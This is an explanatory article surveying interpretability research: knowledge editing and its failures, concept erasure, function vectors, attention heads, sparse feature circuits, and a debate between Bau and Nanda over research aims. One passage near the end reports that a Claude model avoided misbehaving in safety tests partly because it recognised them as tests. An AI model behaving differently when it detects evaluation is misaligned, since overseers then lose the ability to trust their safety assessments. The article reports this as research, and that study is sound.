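Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same weakness when they studied truthfulness, which earlier work had linked to 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads. The best possible edit to those heads worked about as well as adjusting all the heads, but the best edit to 16 randomly chosen heads often did too. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of those edits worked just as well. Truthfulness is a broad trait, and a particular fact may be more localized. Still, a successful edit is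 evidence of location only if comparable edits elsewhere fail.

### Does an edit change knowledge or only an answer?

ROME edits work in one direction only, whereas a person who learned that the Space Needle had moved to Paris could also answer "Which Seattle landmark is now in Paris?" Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. This is because an edit attaches a new value to the key for "Space Needle", and a prompt that begins with "Seattle" uses a different key.

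Editing a fact should also have *ripple effects*, meaning changes to the facts that follow from it. If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is in France, and its visitors pay in euros. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), single ROME edits to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model raised its score for reasoning with the new fact from 7.1 to only 17.4. Its score for preserving unrelated knowledge fell from 56.7 to 23.4. In an older Llama 2 model, the reasoning score fell from 5.9 to 2.4.

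The old answer may also survive the edit. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited a Llama 3 model with three recent methods and then asked it to choose between the old and new answers. In one example, the edited model wrote "DC Universe" when it answered freely but chose the original answer, "New Gods", when given both options. Overall, the edited models chose the new answer much less often than one would expect from the usual scores. Gu and colleagues conclude that editing often fails to replace the underlying memory. Including the old answer in a multiple-choice prompt could itself make that answer more likely, but a model that had lost the old association would not be expected to favor it over the new one.

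Even the new answer appears less reliably than early tests suggested. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct a Llama 2 model's wrong answers to a set of questions. On average, the edited model then answered 38.5% of those questions correctly, whereas earlier research had reported success rates of about 96%. With ROME, it answered 58.5% correctly.

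Much of the gap came from how researchers had scored the answers. They often supplied the correct earlier words of the answer when testing each later word, so one mistake could not lead to another. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name and then kept repeating it, an error that the cut-off would have hidden. When Yang and colleagues let a Llama 3 model generate text until it stopped on its own, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8% on prompts without added instructions.

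### Damage from repeated edits

In practice, facts change one after another, so each edit is made to weights that earlier edits have changed. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this on GPT-J. As the edits accumulated, answers about neighboring subjects grew steadily worse, and the model lost some of the facts that earlier edits had inserted. ROME lost almost three times as many of these facts as MEMIT. In the more realistic tests of Yang and colleagues, ROME's success rate was about 0.1% after 1,000 edits made one at a time.

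This may happen because keys overlap, as they do in the three-landmark case. Each edit slightly changes the values of other keys, and ROME does not adjust for the pairs it has already inserted. Errors too small to matter individually can then add up over a thousand edits.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tried to prevent the errors. It allows only edits in the *null space* of the keys it must protect, meaning edits that give zero when multiplied by any of those keys. In the two-landmark case, an edit whose rows are multiples of (1, 0) never affects the Eiffel Tower's key, (0, 1). Protecting the third landmark's key as well would make any edit impossible. A real model has more dimensions, but its keys leave few directions completely unused, so AlphaEdit also allows edits along directions that barely appear in the keys for a sample of 100,000 facts.

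After 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model, AlphaEdit succeeded on 94.2% of rephrased CounterFact prompts, compared with 64.7% for MEMIT. It also protected facts about neighboring subjects better than MEMIT did, scoring 67.9% against 51.6%, but remained far below the unedited model's 89.5%.

Later studies disagree about how long AlphaEdit remains effective as edits accumulate. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the main results and found that performance held up to 3,000 edits but worsened after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer models. Large numbers of edits also weakened the models' general abilities and their refusal of unsafe requests.

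Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that both AlphaEdit and MEMIT failed after 2,000 successive edits, although making 10,000 edits in a single batch still worked. They derived an update that keeps a running summary of all earlier keys, so that editing facts one at a time gives the same weights, apart from rounding errors, as editing them all together. Their upper bound on the size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, but stays constant with the new update. The update addresses the accumulation of errors but does not make the model infer the consequences of a new fact.

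### Erasing a concept

Removing knowledge is harder to verify than replacing it, because a model can still contain information that it fails to give in an answer. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bau's group aimed to remove a whole topic, such as hazardous biology, while keeping the model fluent and its other knowledge intact. Their method uses the model's own estimate of whether a text belongs to the topic to train a small change to the weights that makes such text less likely. Afterwards the model did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about the erased topic, and performed largely the same on other subjects.

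*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), which Bau co-authored, examined image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step, following a written prompt. An erasure method may reduce the generator's overall ability to produce a concept, or it may only stop prompts from producing it. To tell these apart, the researchers tried to produce the concept in other ways, such as giving the generator part of a picture to complete or altering the steps that remove the noise. These tests brought back some concepts that ordinary prompts no longer produced.

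## From stored facts to procedures, and the work's place in mechanistic interpretability

A model that has learned about the Space Needle must also identify what a prompt requires, such as the tower's city, its height or its name in Spanish. From 2023, Bau's group used causal mediation, the method behind causal tracing, to study how language models represent such operations. The researchers now focused more on activations that determine what the model does with its information than on weights that store an answer.

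### Vectors that trigger a task

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. After "hot: cold, tall: short, dark:", a model will usually write "light" without being told to give opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether some internal vector represents the task. They averaged GPT-J's hidden state at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added this average to the hidden state while the model processed a new word without examples. When they did this at layer 12, GPT-J produced the word's opposite 24.3% of the time.

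To find the attention heads responsible, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the pairs no longer had anything in common. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. After testing all 448 heads on many tasks, they kept the ten with the largest average effect. The *function vector* for a task t is the sum

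$$v_t = \sum_{j\in A} \bar a_j^{\,t},$$

where A is the set of ten heads and ā is a head's average output on intact prompts for that task.

Adding this vector at layer 9 raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks that included translation, capital cities and plurals. In a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, a vector from 100 heads raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. Both results cover only words that the model gets right when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector brings out. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When a prompt asked what a word means, GPT-J gave its opposite in 1.5% of cases without the vector and 55.2% with it.

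A function vector seems to select a procedure that other parts of the model carry out, rather than only making a group of likely answers more probable. The vector for capital cities decodes to likely answers such as "Moscow" and "Paris", but the antonym vector decodes to "lesser", "wrong" and "negate". When Todd and colleagues built a substitute that matched the antonym vector's top 100 words, it reached 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original. Function vectors also have little effect when added in late layers, which suggests that the layers after that point have to act on them. Todd and colleagues didn't locate the weights that carry out the procedure.

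Some tasks can be combined by adding and subtracting their vectors. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "give the capital of the first country in the list", subtracted the one for "copy the first item" and added the one for "copy the last item". The result made GPT-J name the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of that task. The same method made it translate the last word into French only 6% of the time, compared with 45% when it had examples.

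The method doesn't work equally well everywhere. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective function vectors form mainly at particular tokens, such as the colon before an answer. In its tests on Gemma 3 models, the vectors did not trigger tasks without examples.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Researchers had already found *induction heads*, which locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. These heads explain how a model repeats a string, but not how it translates, since a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy a whole word at once.

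Their test uses words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A prompt contains random tokens, then "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, so the model should write "waxwing" next. The researchers saved each head's output just before the model should write "w" and inserted it into a prompt whose first half they had replaced with other tokens. A head that copies one token at a time should help only with "w". If its output also makes "ax" more likely one step later, it has probably copied the word as a unit. With random tokens in place of a real word, the largest effects on the later token were at most a third as large.

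Feucht and colleagues then had models write a second list of words based on a first, while disabling each group of heads by replacing its outputs with averages. Without the concept heads, which copy whole words, Llama 2 got worse at producing translations, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. When the token heads were disabled instead, it could still translate but failed to copy nonsense. It copied ordinary English words in both cases, since either group of heads can do that. With 32 token heads disabled, it paraphrased a sentence instead of repeating it exactly. The separation was less clear in an older model, Pythia, and weaker for words of a single token.

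These heads also bear on the question that Bau's *gato* example left open, whether translation depends on a concept shared between languages. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt and inserted them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt about a different word. The model often gave the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. Moving the outputs of function vector heads between translation prompts changed the language but not the meaning. The model can therefore vary meaning and language largely independently. But the two groups of heads overlap, and in each of the two Llama models, the same head ranks first in both groups.

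### A condition that moves between lists

A model might use different heads to find a fruit in a list, a vehicle or an actor. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found that a 70-billion-weight Llama model uses many of the same ones. The explanation depends on how attention works. A head computes a *query* vector q from the current token and a *key* vector k from each token it can copy from. (These keys are unrelated to the ones in ROME.) The share of attention that token i receives is

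$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}},$$

where d is the length of the vectors. Suppose the list contains only "peach" and "bus", and the exponent is 3 for "peach" and 0 for "bus". Then "peach" receives e³/(e³ + 1), or about 95% of the attention. A different query could favor "bus" without any change to the keys.

The researchers ran the model on a list followed by a request to find the fruit and saved the queries at the end of the prompt. They then inserted them while the model processed a different list with a request to find the vehicle. Replacing the queries in one attention head often had too little effect, because other heads could counteract the change, so the researchers trained a set of on/off switches to choose heads that worked together. When they replaced the queries in 79 heads, less than 2% of the total, the model named the fruit in the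 new list in 86.3% of trials.

The queries still worked about 80% of the time when the first list contained no fruit, so they don't simply carry over an answer. The heads chosen for kinds of object also worked 83.6% of the time for people's professions, but only about half the time for nationalities and almost never for rhymes. When the researchers disabled these heads, accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly fell to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when they disabled 79 random heads. Disabling the heads chosen for counting the matching items reduced accuracy on that task much less, so counting must also rely on something else.

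If the question comes before the list, inserting the queries has almost no effect. The model can then check each item while reading it and mark the matches in the items' own hidden states. To test this, the researchers replaced one item's hidden states with those from a prompt where it was the right answer, and the other items' states with those from prompts where they were wrong. The model tended to choose the marked item even though it didn't fit the question. Changing the order of the prompt can therefore change which parts of the model an operation depends on, so a result about location may hold only for the kind of prompt tested.

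Where training stores information in a model can also affect whether the model can report it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a 40-layer model to make choices for fictional characters with hidden preferences, then asked it how heavily it had weighed each factor. When they trained every layer, the model chose well but described its preferences inaccurately. In this simple setting, with five numerical preferences per character, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers gave markedly more accurate reports.

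### Choosing which part to study

Bau's group studied facts mainly through MLP layers and procedures mainly through attention heads. Both are *mediators*, internal parts of a network through which an input affects the output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that the choice of mediator deserves more attention than it usually gets. Bau co-wrote this survey, and its final version appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026.

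Layers are few enough to test one by one, but each does so many things that finding an effect in one explains little. Attention heads are more specific and are a good unit for studying operations that move information between tokens. But most heads have several functions, and other heads may compensate when a researcher disables one. Neurons are smaller, though many respond to several unrelated kinds of input. A direction in activation space can match a concept better than any single neuron does, but there are infinitely many directions. Finding the right one usually means training an extra model, which can introduce its own errors.

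Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a mediator by purpose. Layers, heads or neurons may be enough for someone who only wants to know where to intervene. A researcher with a hypothesis can search for the combination of activations that plays the proposed role, while one without a hypothesis might start from features learned by a sparse autoencoder. They also say that better mediators almost certainly remain to be found, since most current methods assume that concepts correspond to straight directions, whereas language models appear to represent some concepts, such as the days of the week, as a circle.

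Concepts also differ in how localized they are. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that in three open models, information about a patient's gender was highly localized in MLP layers, while information about race was more spread out. Changing the representation of gender could alter predictions such as the patient's risk of depression. Bau described this kind of test for the loan decision.

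Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, combined the causal methods of Bau's group with learned features. Their autoencoders rewrite an activation vector x as

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon.$$

Each v is a feature's direction, and each f is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. The term b is the same for every input, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affects a choice such as "is" or "are" after "The teacher". They call the features that matter and the connections between them a *circuit*.

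In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance at matching verbs to subjects. It took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison somewhat favors features because it includes error terms, each of which is a whole vector and can hold far more information than one neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms from the hidden states, the model's performance dropped severely. The gap between features and neurons also seems to conflict with the results of Arora and colleagues, who found neurons as sparse as learned features. This may be partly because Marks and colleagues counted every number in a layer's output as a neuron, while Arora and colleagues looked at neurons inside the MLPs.

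Marks and colleagues also used the features to correct a classifier. They trained it to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. On a balanced set that also included female professors and male nurses, it identified the profession 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. A person then inspected the 67 features in its circuit and judged 55 irrelevant to the task. Removing those raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54.0%, close to chance. The researchers could not do the same with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

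### Access to the inside of a model

All these experiments require reading or changing a model's activations, but a commercial chatbot service normally returns only the model's output. Companies such as Meta publish the weights of some models, but the largest are difficult to run. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of memory on specialized chips. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Much stronger open models were available for part of that period.

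NNsight, the group's software, lets a researcher describe an experiment in ordinary Python. In one demonstration, a few lines of code set three neurons in a Llama model to a high value, which makes the model complete "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". NNsight can send the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large models loaded on shared machines, runs the experiment there, and returns only the values requested. Many people can use the same model at once because none of their changes are permanent. According to Bau, the US National Science Foundation is providing $9 million for the project.

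NDIF can't give researchers access to the internals of models whose owners keep the weights secret, such as GPT-4 and Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could offer this access without releasing the weights, and encourage them to do so. For now, a company's own staff can run experiments on its models that outsiders cannot. Anthropic, for instance, has an internal system for inspecting and changing its large models.

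### The dispute over aims

In December 2025, Bau responded publicly to Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the study of noise in causal tracing. Nanda's team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and now chooses problems that could help make advanced AI safe. It checks its progress with *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks chosen because success on them would be evidence of progress toward that goal.

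One of Nanda's examples comes from Anthropic. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model showed no misbehavior in the company's existing safety tests, partly because it detected that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a vector representing this awareness, the rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%. Nanda's team contrasts such results with its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team improved the autoencoders' technical scores but learned little about whether they were useful. When it tried practical tasks, it hoped that classifiers built on the learned features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

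Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, divides his lab's goals into three groups. The *adversarial* goal is to detect when a model's output differs from what it represents internally, for example when it lies. He considers this goal the most practical. The *empowerment* goal is to help people understand the world as AI becomes more capable, including by teaching them things that only AI systems have learned. Bau thinks this goal is the most important and that researchers neglect it. The *scientific* goal is to find out what thinking, belief and meaning are, now that people have a second example of intelligence they can take apart. He places the studies of facts, function vectors, filter heads and copying in this group.

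Although Bau ranks empowerment higher, his essay mainly defends the scientific goal. He compares interpretability to glassmaking in Venice. Craftsmen there made lenses for spectacles, and Galileo later used such glass to build a telescope. Pointing the telescope at the sky had no practical purpose, but it gave him evidence that changed how people understood the universe. A reader objected that Galileo was pursuing one of the great questions of his time rather than acting on idle curiosity. Bau agreed, revised the essay and added that some questions matter more than others.

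Nanda also accepts that open-ended exploration can produce important insights, and he doesn't want all work on ambitious reverse-engineering to stop. But he warns that a result can be intellectually satisfying without being important, so he wants exploratory projects to face a practical test before they go on too long. The function vector experiments tested whether the explanation was correct, not whether it would make AI safer. For Bau, a better understanding of how a model represents a task can be reason enough to do the work.
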